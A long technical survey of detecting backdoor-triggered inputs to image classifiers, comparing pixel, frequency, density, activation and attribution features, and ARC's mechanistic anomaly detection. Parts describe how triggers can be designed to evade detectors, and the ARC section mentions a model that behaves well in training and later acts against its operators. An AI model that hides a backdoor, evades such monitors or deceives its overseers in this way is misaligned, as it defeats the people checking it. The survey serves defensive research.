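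A typicality test also depends on the representation. It flags points whose log-density is far from the average log-density, because most high-dimensional data lie away from the density's peak. Mapping the data through their cumulative distribution function gives every point a log-density of 0, which is also the average, so the test flags no points.

A detector can avoid this problem by dividing the density of clean data by the density of some alternative. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Kasieczka and colleagues found that a classifier trained to approximate such a ratio performed equally well in all coordinates, but they trained it on a mixture containing 10% anomalies. A defender who has only clean images has to guess the alternative density.

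The probability of a whole region also stays the same when the brightness scale changes. For example, the same share of clean digits has a bright bottom corner on any scale, as long as the threshold for "bright" is converted too, but someone still has to choose which regions to count.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that density alone can be read as a density ratio whose alternative distribution is uniform. A defender who thresholds density in some feature space therefore implicitly assumes that triggered inputs will be spread evenly over that space, so choosing the features also means guessing how the attack will behave.

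The proofs show that bad coordinates exist, but the features people actually use may not be bad. The proofs also assume that clean data have some density everywhere. Gu and colleagues' single bright pixel, in a corner that is always dark in clean images, puts the image outside the range of clean data, and no invertible transformation can bring it back in. Le Lan and Dinh point out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise gives every point some density. The proofs are also for continuous values, whereas image files store whole numbers, but Le Lan and Dinh note that choices about how to round or group values raise a similar problem.

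### Irrelevant features hide a signal

A defender who is unsure which features will reveal a trigger can make it harder to detect by recording as many as possible. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) illustrates this with a detector that learns from photographs of ordinary birds and then has to find birds with very long beaks. The ideal feature space would contain only beak length. Since nobody knows in advance that beaks will matter, the detector also records species, pose and background, and ordinary variation in these obscures the difference in beaks.

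In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) calculate the loss in a simple model. A clean input has d independent features, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. An anomalous input differs only in that one feature has mean Δ. The detector flags inputs with low likelihood under the clean distribution, or equivalently, those whose squared features have a large sum.

For clean inputs, this sum has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). The shifted feature raises the mean by Δ², however many other features there are. As d grows, the signal stays the same size while the noise increases. For large d, the detector's advantage over random guessing is approximately

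TPR − FPR ≈ (Δ² / √(2d)) · e^(−y²/2) / √(2π),

where y is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the clean mean. The advantage is proportional to 1/√d, so a hundred times as many features leave a tenth of it.

This illustrative calculation does not come from the paper. Suppose a trigger shifts one feature by 4 standard deviations and the defender accepts a false-positive rate of 5%. A detector that uses only that feature catches about 98% of triggered inputs. If it instead sums the squares of 10 features, it catches about 79%. With 100 features it catches about 29%, and with 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, about 11%. The trigger would have to shift its feature by about 13 standard deviations for the 784-feature detector to catch 98%.

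Some of this loss comes from the way the detector combines features. Suppose it instead flags an input when any one of the 784 features is extreme, with the threshold again set for 5% false positives. By the same kind of calculation, it catches about 53% of triggered inputs, but only because the trigger concentrates its effect in one feature. If the same total shift is spread evenly, each feature moves by only 0.14 standard deviations. This detector then catches about 6%, barely more than its false-positive rate, while the sum of squares still catches 11%. The best way to combine features therefore also depends on how the trigger's effect is spread across them.

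Reiss and colleagues first looked for the effect in medical records with eight measurements per patient. They fitted a nearest-neighbour detector to healthy patients and used it to find patients with diabetes, adding the measurements in order of relevance. Performance rose up to the fourth measurement and then fell with each of the other four.

They then tested image features from several networks. With features from DINO, a network pretrained without labels, a nearest-neighbour detector identified a different model of car with an AUROC of 99.9%. Its AUROC was only 60.0% for an unusual facial expression and 60.6% for an unusual beard style. When they trained a linear classifier on the same features with labelled examples of the anomalies, its AUROC was 89.2% for expressions and 94.2% for beards, so the features did contain much of the information needed to detect them.

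That comparison does not isolate the effect of irrelevant features, because any classifier trained on the anomalies has an advantage over a detector that wasn't. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers trained a network to classify one attribute, using labels for normal images only, and then ran the nearest-neighbour detector on its features. For unusual expressions, the AUROC was 70.8% when the network had learned to classify expressions, but 55.3%, close to chance, when it had learned to identify people.

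The mathematical model is much simpler than a real network, whose features are correlated and often far from Gaussian. Reiss and colleagues leave more complex distributions to future work. Hoshen concludes that a detector should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one, but this does not explain how to find that set when the trigger is unknown.

### Directions in which clean data barely vary

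Clean data offer one clue about which features to keep. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original features with uncorrelated combinations of them, called components, and ranks them by variance. Tax and Müller (2003), in *Feature Extraction for One-Class Classification*, found that when only one class is available, the components with the least variance are the most informative. People using PCA to simplify a classification problem usually keep the components with the most variance instead, hoping that these contain the differences between classes.

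The weighting in the Mahalanobis distance shows why. If yᵢ is an input's deviation from the mean along component i, and λᵢ is the variance of clean data along it, then

D² = Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ.

Suppose a trigger moves an input by 0.4 along some component. This adds 16 to the score if clean data have a standard deviation of 0.1 along that component, but only 0.01 if the standard deviation is 4. High-variance components capture the ordinary differences between clean images, so a change along them has to be large to stand out.

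Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, tested this on MVTec AD, a factory-inspection data set with photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, some with subtle defects. They took features from a network trained to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs, fitted a Gaussian to the features of defect-free examples, and scored new images by their Mahalanobis distance from it. The results below are for 272 features from one layer of the network.

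| Components kept | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 96.7% |
| Highest-variance components, with 99% of the variance | 93.4% |
| Highest-variance components, with 95% of the variance | 87.1% |
| Lowest-variance components, with 1% of the variance | 96.1% |
| Lowest-variance components, with 0.01% of the variance | 89.6% |

Discarding the components responsible for the last 1% of the variance did more harm than discarding those responsible for the other 99%. The method in the last row of the table uses only about 16 components on average, and it still beats the 82.9% AUROC of plain Euclidean distance on all 272 features.

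Rippel and colleagues suggest that this is why networks trained only on normal images often make poor detectors. Such a network is unlikely to learn a feature that never varies in its training data. A network pretrained on a wide range of photographs already has features for scratches and dents, even if those features take nearly the same value on every clean product. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection*, a 2023 paper, likewise keeps the lowest-variance components because defects are subtle.

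Low-variance components are also the hardest to estimate. With few clean images, a direction can appear to have almost no variance by chance, and dividing by that variance gives ordinary new images very high scores. Using a smaller network, Rippel and colleagues set a threshold that should have produced 0.3% false positives if the features were Gaussian. The actual rate was 13.5% with all components, 5.8% with only the high-variance components, and 18.9% with only the low-variance ones. A threshold set on held-out images would lower the false-positive rate, but the detector would also miss more anomalies.

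In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) asked whether the directions useful for detecting outliers are also the ones a network uses to classify. They took 512 features from the final hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as outliers. The nine components with the most variance classified CIFAR-10 images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512. The other 503 reached only 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. However, those 503 components detected house numbers with an AUROC of 94.05%, compared with 93.92% for the full set and 88.09% for the top nine.

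The best evidence that these inputs were unusual lay in directions that hardly affected the network's classifications, so a detector restricted to what the network uses would have discarded most of that evidence. But a trigger must change the output to be useful to an attacker, while an image of a house number doesn't have to affect the classifier in any particular way.

### Features that describe how the output was produced

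An attacker can make a trigger faint, spread it over the whole image or disguise it as a pair of glasses, but the trigger still has to influence the output. This suggests choosing features that measure what the output depended on. For example, a backdoored network may give the same label to a speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a yellow square on it, but the label should depend on the digits in the first case and depends on the square in the second. Such features could also reduce noise from irrelevant variation, such as a cluttered background, if it has little effect on the output.

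A trigger that changes the network's output must change some value in every layer, because if a triggered image and its clean copy produced identical values throughout one layer, everything after it would be identical too, including the output. But these changes may not look anomalous to a run-time detector, which never sees the clean copy. It compares the triggered image with clean images in general, including genuine speed-limit signs, so it would miss a change from one normal state to another.

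Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems safe, developed a general form of the idea called mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduces it with a model that predicts what security cameras will show. The cameras normally show a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there. If a robber swaps it for a fake or tampers with the cameras, the picture may be identical, but the reason for it has changed. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

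In ARC's formulation, f(x) is a property of a model's output that varies across a trusted data set. For a new input x\*, ARC asks how much of the difference between f(x\*) and the average can be explained by the mechanisms that explain the variation on trusted data. A mechanistic anomaly is an input that the model handles in a new way, so an innocuous-looking image can be one, and an odd-looking image is normal if the model handles it in the usual way.

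ARC proposed backdoor detection as a test problem because a backdoored model has two mechanisms for producing the same output, and researchers know which inputs activate each one. In the harder version, the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor. ARC is more concerned about a model that behaves well during training for strategic reasons and then acts against its operators.

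The proposed test breaks an explanation of the model's behaviour into parts. It considers every subset of parts that still explains nearly all of the behaviour on trusted data, and flags a new input if any of these subsets fails to explain the model's output on it. In the traffic-sign case, the parts left after removing "the model responds to yellow squares" would still explain nearly every "speed limit" label on clean images, but they wouldn't explain the label on the stop sign, so the test would flag it.

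ARC acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation and that the test would raise false alarms. If clean outputs have many different causes, each rare, the test could remove any one of them just as it would the backdoor. A more serious difficulty is that a model can do the right thing for an unusual reason. If every trusted recording shows a vault that nobody tried to rob, successfully stopping a robber is also a new reason for the diamond to be there.

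In the LessWrong post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can define "the usual reason" well enough. A narrow definition produces false alarms whenever the robber brings a different kind of drill. A broad one misses bad cases, since a scheming model could be said to always act for the same reason, to gain power. The researcher adds that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm for the general problem. Backdoor detection has a milder version of this difficulty. A model might recognise a snow-covered stop sign from its eight-sided outline instead of its lettering, and a detector that looks for unusual reasons could justifiably flag the image.

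### Influence can look normal too

A trigger that determines the output may still look normal, depending on what the defender measures. Suppose a network's score for "speed limit" is the sum of contributions from two hidden features, one for digits and one for a round border. A genuine speed limit sign gets 5 points from each. A stop sign with a sticker gets 10 from the first and none from the second. A detector that records only the total gets 10 for both signs, while one that records the two contributions separately can tell them apart. If the attacker makes the sticker contribute 5 points through each feature, neither detector can distinguish the signs, and the defender has to look at an earlier layer or at the pixels.

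Different measures of influence can also give different results. The gradient, a common measure, gives the change in output for a very small change in input. Another measure is the change in output when part of the input is removed. Suppose the sticker raises the probability of "speed limit" from 0.7% to 99.995%. Removing it would lower the probability by about 99 percentage points. But the gradient is nearly zero, because the probability is already so close to 100% that a slight change to the sticker has almost no effect. The gradient is also nearly zero for clean images that the network classifies with great confidence.

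The same problem arises in the detector from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which checks whether trusted examples can explain the model's behaviour on a new input. The detector makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the original model's prediction as the correct label. If the losses on two inputs rise and fall together across the copies, the two predictions probably depend on the same weights. The new input is suspicious if its loss does not move with that of any class of trusted examples.

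Their theoretical argument resembles the one for low-variance directions. Changing the weights in some directions quickly damages performance on clean data, while changes in other directions, called flat directions, make little difference. A backdoor has to leave clean accuracy intact, so the researchers expect it to rely mostly on flat directions. The covariance between the losses on two inputs z and z′ is approximately

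∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, H measures how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, and β and γ are constants that control the sampling. The inverse gives the most weight to flat directions, much as the Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to directions in which clean data barely vary.

Covariance is the measure of influence that follows most directly from this theory, but Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default. They found that losses on anomalous inputs tend to fluctuate more when the weights change, and these fluctuations can dominate the covariance. Suppose the loss on a trusted example has a standard deviation of 1. A clean input whose loss has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the trusted loss has a covariance of 0.8 with it. A triggered input whose loss has a standard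 deviation of 4 and a correlation of only 0.2 also has a covariance of 0.8. The triggered input therefore looks normal by covariance but anomalous by correlation, although both measures use the same altered models and losses.

When it used correlation, the method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four data sets on BackdoorBench, a standard set of image backdoors. The next-best method averaged 0.83. This supports the case for measuring influence, but the theory assumes that the backdoor uses different weights than clean predictions do. An attacker who controls training could try to make the backdoor reuse the same weights.

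Results from language models are more mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes detectors that use many kinds of features, including attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much replacing a hidden value would change the output. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous behaviour very well on certain tasks, but none worked on all of them.

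## Raw pixels and image frequencies

The simplest feature space is the image itself. For a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, a pixel detector compares the 784 brightness values with the corresponding values in clean digits, without using the model.

Suppose an attacker puts a white 3-by-3-pixel patch in a dark corner of an image of a handwritten digit. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the patch changes 9 values by 1 each and adds 9 to the squared distance from a clean digit. Ordinary handwriting varies more than that. If a "1" is a stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide, moving it one pixel to the right darkens 20 pixels and brightens 20 others, for a squared distance of 40. Two digits by different people could easily be at a squared distance of 100. The patch raises this to 109, which increases the distance only from 10 to about 10.4.

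Dividing each pixel by its standard deviation helps if the patch sits where clean digits are always dark, but photographs rarely have such a place. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured how far different triggers move the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. The average Euclidean distance was 2.8 for a patch, 4.9 for a blended trigger, 1.4 for warping and 0.5 for a trigger that slightly coarsens the colour values. Brightness values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two random clean photographs are nearly 20 apart. One patch attack used a stronger trigger at run time than in training. It moved training images by 2.1 and run-time images by 6.8, which is only about a third of the distance between two clean photographs.

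### An early success with a different kind of trigger

*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), one of the first attempts to filter inputs, had a high detection rate. Liu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten MNIST digits and 864 images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts, and gave the printed fours a label of the attacker's choice. The network assigned that label to 99.2% of new printed fours.

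To detect these images, the researchers trained ten classifiers on clean digits, each to separate one digit from the other nine, and flagged any image that all ten rejected. Decision trees detected 99.8% of the printed fours with a false-positive rate of 12.2%, while SVMs detected 72.6% with a false-positive rate of 13.4%.

The trigger in this experiment was the whole image. Printed and handwritten fours come from visibly different distributions, and the differences between them were spread over the entire image. A handwritten four with a small patch in the corner would still look like a handwritten four, so the classifier for fours would probably accept it. The method also needs a label for every clean image, which a one-class detector doesn't need.

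*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) found a similar divide among triggers that make a classifier output pieces of its training images. A detector based on pixel entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are, perfectly detected triggers drawn as artificial patterns but could not reliably detect triggers that kept most characteristics of ordinary images.

### Density models favour simple images

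A defender can use probability density instead of distances between images, training a generative model on clean images and flagging inputs to which it assigns low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46, but photographs of house numbers, a subject absent from the training data, averaged 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the model therefore rated the house numbers as more likely by an average of about 3,300 bits.

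A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Two other types of generative model had the same problem. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

One explanation is that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate to one another instead of what the image shows, as *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found. Simple images have predictable neighbouring pixels, so flows give them high likelihoods. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that image complexity, estimated from the size of the losslessly compressed file, accounts for most of the variation in likelihood. Using compressed size as the anomaly score would give almost the same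 results as using likelihood.

A model can assign high density to simple images but rarely generate them. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes this to volume, because the high-density region containing these images can be so thin that it holds little probability. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms that the problem persists in rectified flows, a recent type of image generator.

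None of these studies scored triggered images, but their results suggest which triggers a density model would miss. A noisy patch makes an image harder to compress, which should lower its likelihood. A plain square over a textured background makes the image simpler, so its likelihood may rise. Either effect is small if the patch is small. A CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 10,600 bits at 3.46 bits per value, and the 27 colour values under a 3-by-3 patch account for about 93 of them, or less than 1%.

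*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) proposes perturbing inputs more strongly the less they resemble a stored bank of clean images. This correction restores the expected ranking even when the flow receives meaningless noise instead of the image, so much of the useful information probably comes from the comparison with clean images rather than from what the flow learned about pixels.

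### How a cosine transform exposes a trigger

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. For an N-by-N image with brightness g(x, y), the coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

D(u, v) = w(u) · w(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ g(x, y) · cos[π(x + ½)u / N] · cos[π(y + ½)v / N],

where x, y, u and v run from 0 to N − 1 and w is a scaling constant. D(0, 0) is proportional to the average brightness. Larger values of u and v correspond to patterns that alternate more quickly between light and dark.

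With the standard scaling, the DCT is a rotation of the pixel space, so it leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged. It helps because of how clean photographs are distributed in the new coordinates. Zeng and colleagues note that the average spectrum of natural images falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency, so high-frequency coefficients are close to zero and vary little. A single bright pixel near the middle of an image spreads its energy about evenly over all frequencies, so about three quarters of it is in coefficients with at least one frequency in the upper half of the range, where clean photographs have very little energy.

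A detector that standardises each coefficient will therefore magnify this change. The Mahalanobis distance could in principle do the same with raw pixels, because rotating the feature space doesn't affect it, but the defender would have to estimate a covariance matrix for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. DCT coefficients are roughly uncorrelated, so the defender can use them without estimating that matrix.

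Sharp edges are only one source of high frequencies. Blending two unrelated photographs makes neighbouring pixels less alike, even if neither photograph has unusual frequencies by itself. Triggers made with a generative adversarial network, such as an artificial smile, contain traces of the steps the network uses to enlarge its images.

### What Zeng and colleagues measured

Zeng and colleagues trained their detector, a supervised network, on clean images and their own imitation triggers. They tested it on triggers it had not seen and compared it with a network trained on the raw pixels of the same images. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. Half of the test images were clean, so the false-positive rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

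| | DCT coefficients | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| White square patch detected | 90.5% | 1.4% |
| Blended cartoon detected | 96.3% | 30.9% |
| Watermark detected | 99.99% | 72.2% |
| Faint noise pattern detected | 99.99% | 56.5% |
| False-positive rate | 2.3% | 1.9% |

On raw pixels, the network detected the patch no more often than it flagged clean images. The pixels contain the same information as the DCT coefficients, so the network failed because of what it learned from the imitation triggers. Even with the DCT, detecting patches required a fairly large network. A linear detector caught every watermark but only 28% of patches, and the results in the table required six convolutional layers.

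The false-positive rate was about 12% for a detector trained and tested on German traffic signs, but about 63% for one trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the same signs. Fine-tuning the second detector on 100 clean traffic-sign images cut its false-positive rate to about 17%, but also cut its detection rate for the blended cartoon from 96% to 46%. Whether a frequency is unusual therefore depends on the images the defender expects.

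Zeng and colleagues largely removed the high-frequency trace by optimising smooth triggers to contain no high frequencies. On German traffic signs, a smooth trigger had an attack success rate of 97.9%, and the existing detector caught only 55% of the triggered images. After fine-tuning on images with this trigger, the detector caught 86%. A similarly fine-tuned detector for CIFAR-10 caught 89% of unseen triggers blurred with a low-pass filter. But fine-tuning on a simple blurred trigger did not help with other smooth ones, so the defender had to anticipate the attacker's stronger design.

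### Learning normal frequencies from clean images

A one-class detector can avoid using imitation triggers. *CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) divides each image into blocks of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 pixels and computes the DCT of each block. It builds a dictionary of 1,000 spectra from clean blocks and approximates each new block with a combination of five entries. It treats a block as suspicious if the approximation error is unusually large.

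Small blocks keep the rest of the image from hiding a patch. A 3-by-3 patch covers about 1% of a 28-by-28 digit, but it can cover 9 of the 16 pixels in one block. The disadvantage is that each image now involves many tests. If p is the false-positive rate for a single block and an image has K² blocks, Javaheripi and colleagues give the rate for the whole image as

FPR = 1 − (1 − p)^(K²).

A 32-by-32 image has 64 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, so keeping the false-positive rate at 1% per image requires a rate of about 0.016% per block. The researchers set the threshold with a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which does not require the errors to be Gaussian. They also discard small isolated alarms, because a real trigger tends to affect a connected area.

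The full defence combines the frequency detector with a second detector that uses hidden activations. It reduced the attack success rate to 0% for white squares on handwritten digits and traffic signs, and to 1.7% for a Firefox logo on traffic signs. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. These results don't measure how well the frequency detector works alone. Javaheripi and colleagues caution that physical triggers, such as a sticky note, might evade the frequency detector.

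### Recent work in frequency space

Newer triggers can be difficult to detect from frequencies alone. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) describes a linear detector trained on the frequency spectra of clean and triggered images. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its detection rate and the share of clean images it accepts) was between 59% and 87%, even when the training and test images had the same kind of trigger. Chance is 50%. A one-class detector would have no triggered examples to learn from. But a more flexible detector might do better, as the larger networks of Zeng and colleagues did on patches.

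Several defences now combine frequencies with information from the model. *Don't FREAK Out* (2023) detects backdoored inputs using the model's sensitivity to different frequencies. Its detection rates were 91% to 99.8% against three attacks that put their triggers in the frequency domain, with false-positive rates of 2% to 7%. *Lite-BD* (2026) describes a defence that removes one frequency band at a time and queries the model after each removal. If removing a band restores the original label, that band probably contains the trigger.

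Other methods apply frequency analysis to model updates or to the gradients that training examples produce, rather than to the image (reviewed in *ProtegoFed*, 2026). These methods can find poisoned data during training, but a customer who receives only a finished model can't use them.

### Features from an independent encoder

Pixel and frequency detectors need no access to the suspect model, and an attacker who controls its training cannot alter their features. The attacker can still design a trigger to look normal in those features, as smooth triggers do. More fundamentally, these detectors cannot detect whether the model reacts to a pattern. They give a photograph of a person in reading glasses the same score whether the glasses activate a backdoor or the model has no backdoor.

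The size of the change in the image is also a poor guide to how far triggered inputs separate from clean ones in the model's hidden features. Tajalli and colleagues compared 76 combinations of attack, data set and poisoning rate, and the rank correlation between measures of the two averaged −0.11.

As a middle course, the defender could compute features with a trusted, independent image encoder. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) recommends such features so that density models don't learn only local pixel patterns. Rippel and colleagues used this approach to find small factory defects, but their clean images showed nearly identical products, whereas photographs of traffic vary far more.

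An encoder that captures only what an image depicts could also discard a trigger such as a sticker on a stop sign. Tajalli and colleagues measured how far triggers move CIFAR-10 images in the features of an independent network. The distance was 0.048 for a blended trigger but only about 0.004 each for a patch trigger and a warping trigger.

Detection results from a backdoored encoder may not carry over to an independent one. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that ordinary outlier detectors find poisoned images with high accuracy in the features of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. That CLIP model had been trained on the poisoned images, which lay in sparsely populated parts of its feature space. An independent encoder has not learned the trigger, so there is no reason to expect triggered images to lie in sparse regions of its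 feature space.

Existing defences instead use a trusted model to check the suspect model's output or the training labels. *VDC* (2023) uses a multimodal language model to check whether training images match their labels, and *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses a separate CLIP model to find poisoned training examples. At run time, a defender could compare a trusted model's interpretation of an image with the suspect model's prediction. If the suspect model labelled a stop sign "speed limit", the defender could flag the image whatever the trigger looked like, provided that the trusted model could recognise the sign.

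*DEFUSE* (2026) applies a related idea to backdoored encoders. A generative model trained on clean data estimates how likely an image is, given the suspect encoder's representation of it. A triggered image should score low because its visible content does not match its representation. Reconstructing the exact pixels proved too difficult, so the method checks whether the generated image has the same meaning as the input.

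*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses an independent encoder to describe separate regions of an image. The defence replaces one region at a time with plausible content and flags the region if the suspect model's prediction changes. The encoder mainly recognises regions similar to ones already examined, which avoids repeated queries. The defence reduced the attack success rate to as low as 1.16%, but that result does not show whether the encoder's features could reveal triggers without the queries. None of these defences fits a one-class detector to a trusted encoder's features alone, so the detection rate of such a detector on backdoor triggers is still unknown.

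## Attribution maps

Unlike pixels and frequencies, an attribution map depends on the model as well as the image. Reading glasses that activate a backdoor should therefore score higher than they would in a clean model. A defender can attribute the prediction either to the pixels or to the values in a hidden layer.

### Computing a map

The simplest attribution is the gradient, but it can be near zero even for a sticker that completely determines the prediction.

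Integrated Gradients avoids this by comparing the image with a baseline, usually a neutral image such as a black one. If x is the image, xᵇ the baseline and F the model's output for the predicted label, the attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢᵇ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(xᵇ + α(x − xᵇ)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

The integral follows a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the image (α = 1). Software approximates it by averaging the gradient at points along the line. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 points. The attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(xᵇ). If the baseline is the same stop sign without the sticker, the attributions of the pixels under the sticker therefore add up to the entire increase in the probability of "speed limit".

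A linear model shows how much the baseline matters. Let the "speed limit" score be F = 2x₁ + 8x₂, where x₁ is the brightness of a pixel in the lettering, x₂ is the brightness of a pixel under the sticker, and both range from 0 to 1. The gradient is the same everywhere, so each attribution is the pixel's weight times its difference from the baseline. If both pixels are white and the baseline is black, the attributions are 2 and 8, which add up to the score of 10. With a white baseline, both attributions are 0 and the sticker does not appear on the map. A black sticker would also be missing from the map if the baseline were black.

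Attribution in this linear model just multiplies each pixel by its weight. If the second pixel has a brightness of 0.1 without the sticker, the sticker changes its brightness by 0.9 but its attribution by 7.2. The larger change helps a detector that uses plain distances, but not one that standardises each feature, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Attributions can give such a detector new information only when the gradients vary from image to image, as they do in real networks.

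DeepSHAP is a faster alternative to Integrated Gradients. It compares the network's internal values for the image with those for the baseline, then works backwards through the layers, dividing the difference in output among the features that produced it. The result approximates Shapley values, which in game theory credit each player with their average contribution over every order in which the players could join. With several baselines, it averages the results. With a single baseline, it gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients for the linear model above.

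Grad-CAM produces coarser maps. It uses the feature maps of a convolutional layer, which are small grids recording where in the image certain patterns occur. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, Grad-CAM computes

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ · Aᵏ),

where wₖ is the average gradient of the output over all positions in Aᵏ, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. If the grid is 4 by 4 and the image 32 by 32, each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the map cannot outline a sticker 3 pixels wide.

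### How MISA uses the map

Kiourti and colleagues built a run-time detector, MISA, expecting a trigger to receive high attributions where clean images have low ones. MISA computes an attribution map for the model's predicted label, and a one-class SVM fitted to the maps of clean images tests whether the map is unusual. If it is, MISA extracts a candidate trigger by keeping only features with attributions more than two standard deviations above the map's mean. It pastes this candidate into 100 random clean images with other labels. If at least half of them switch to the predicted label, MISA flags the input.

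The pasting test relies on the trigger working on almost any image. If a stop sign has a trigger sticker, MISA's map should highlight the sticker, and pasting it onto 100 other signs should make the model classify most of them as "speed limit". On a clean stop sign, the map might highlight part of the lettering, but pasting that onto other signs should rarely make the model classify them as stop signs.

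MISA starts with the input pixels. If it finds nothing there, it repeats the procedure at one hidden layer after another, pasting hidden values instead of pixels.

The researchers tested MISA on 409 backdoored models and four clean ones, trained on MNIST digits, Fashion MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. Of the backdoored models, 376 responded to a single fixed trigger, such as a patch, scattered pixels, noise, an Instagram filter or a smooth trigger. The other 33 responded to a set of patches in nine possible locations. The networks were small, with two to six convolutional layers. Each SVM used ν = 0.7 and γ = 0.2 and was trained on at least 8,000 clean maps, a much larger clean set than the ten images per class that Fu and colleagues used.

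MISA's false-positive rate for fixed triggers averaged 15.5% but varied widely between data sets. It was 0.5% on digits, 15.0% on CIFAR-10, 18.7% on traffic signs and 27.7% on clothing. The detection rate was 90.8% on digits and at least 97.6% on the others. For the varying patches, MISA detected 98.7% of triggered images on average, with a false-positive rate of 13.8%. Its detection rate was higher than that of the baseline, STRIP, on every data set.

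### The same SVM on pixels, activations and attributions

Kiourti and colleagues also fitted SVMs directly to pixels and hidden activations for some models, to see whether attributions were responsible for these results. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate, before any pasting test.

| Features | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
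| Raw pixels | 65.9% / 100% | 43.4% / 100% | 44.3% / 100% | 57.4% / 100% |
| Attributions to pixels | 99.5% / 69.6% | 97.0% / 60.0% | 100% / 100% | 98.9% / 46.9% |
| Last-layer activations | 70.0% / 70.1% | 67.4% / 85.0% | 63.4% / 98.4% | 75.8% / 100% |
| Attributions to last-layer activations | 99.0% / 70.5% | 99.0% / 71.1% | 100% / 70.3% | 99.2% / 70.6% |

Attributions look far better, but the detector's settings explain some of these numbers. With ν = 0.7, the SVM should flag about 70% of clean images. The false-positive rates for attributions to the last layer are almost exactly 70%, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the features.

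The results for digits give the cleanest comparison. Using last-layer activations, the SVM flagged 70.0% of triggered images and 70.1% of clean ones, no better than random. Using attributions to the same layer, it flagged 99.0% of triggered images at nearly the same false-positive rate. In this case, the attributions clearly gave this detector information that it did not get from the activations.

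The pixel results are harder to interpret because the SVM flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. An overly narrow kernel is a poor explanation, because it makes every new image look isolated and so should produce alarms for triggered images too. Treating an alarm as a sign that the image is clean would have caught between 34% and 57% of triggered images with almost no false positives. The two groups therefore differed in pixel space, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector is designed to find. They may have differed in preprocessing, or in whether the SVM was trained on the underlying images. Kiourti and colleagues do not discuss this.

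They also do not report tuning the SVM separately for each feature space, although the same γ can produce very different detectors. If attributions explain a probability and none are negative, they add up to at most 1, so the squared distance between two maps is at most 2. With γ = 0.2, their similarity is at least 0.67, whereas two handwritten digits can have a similarity of almost zero in pixel space. A pixel or activation detector with a better γ might have done much better than those in the table. Bad settings also affected attributions, since the SVM flagged every CIFAR-10 image when it used attributions to pixels.

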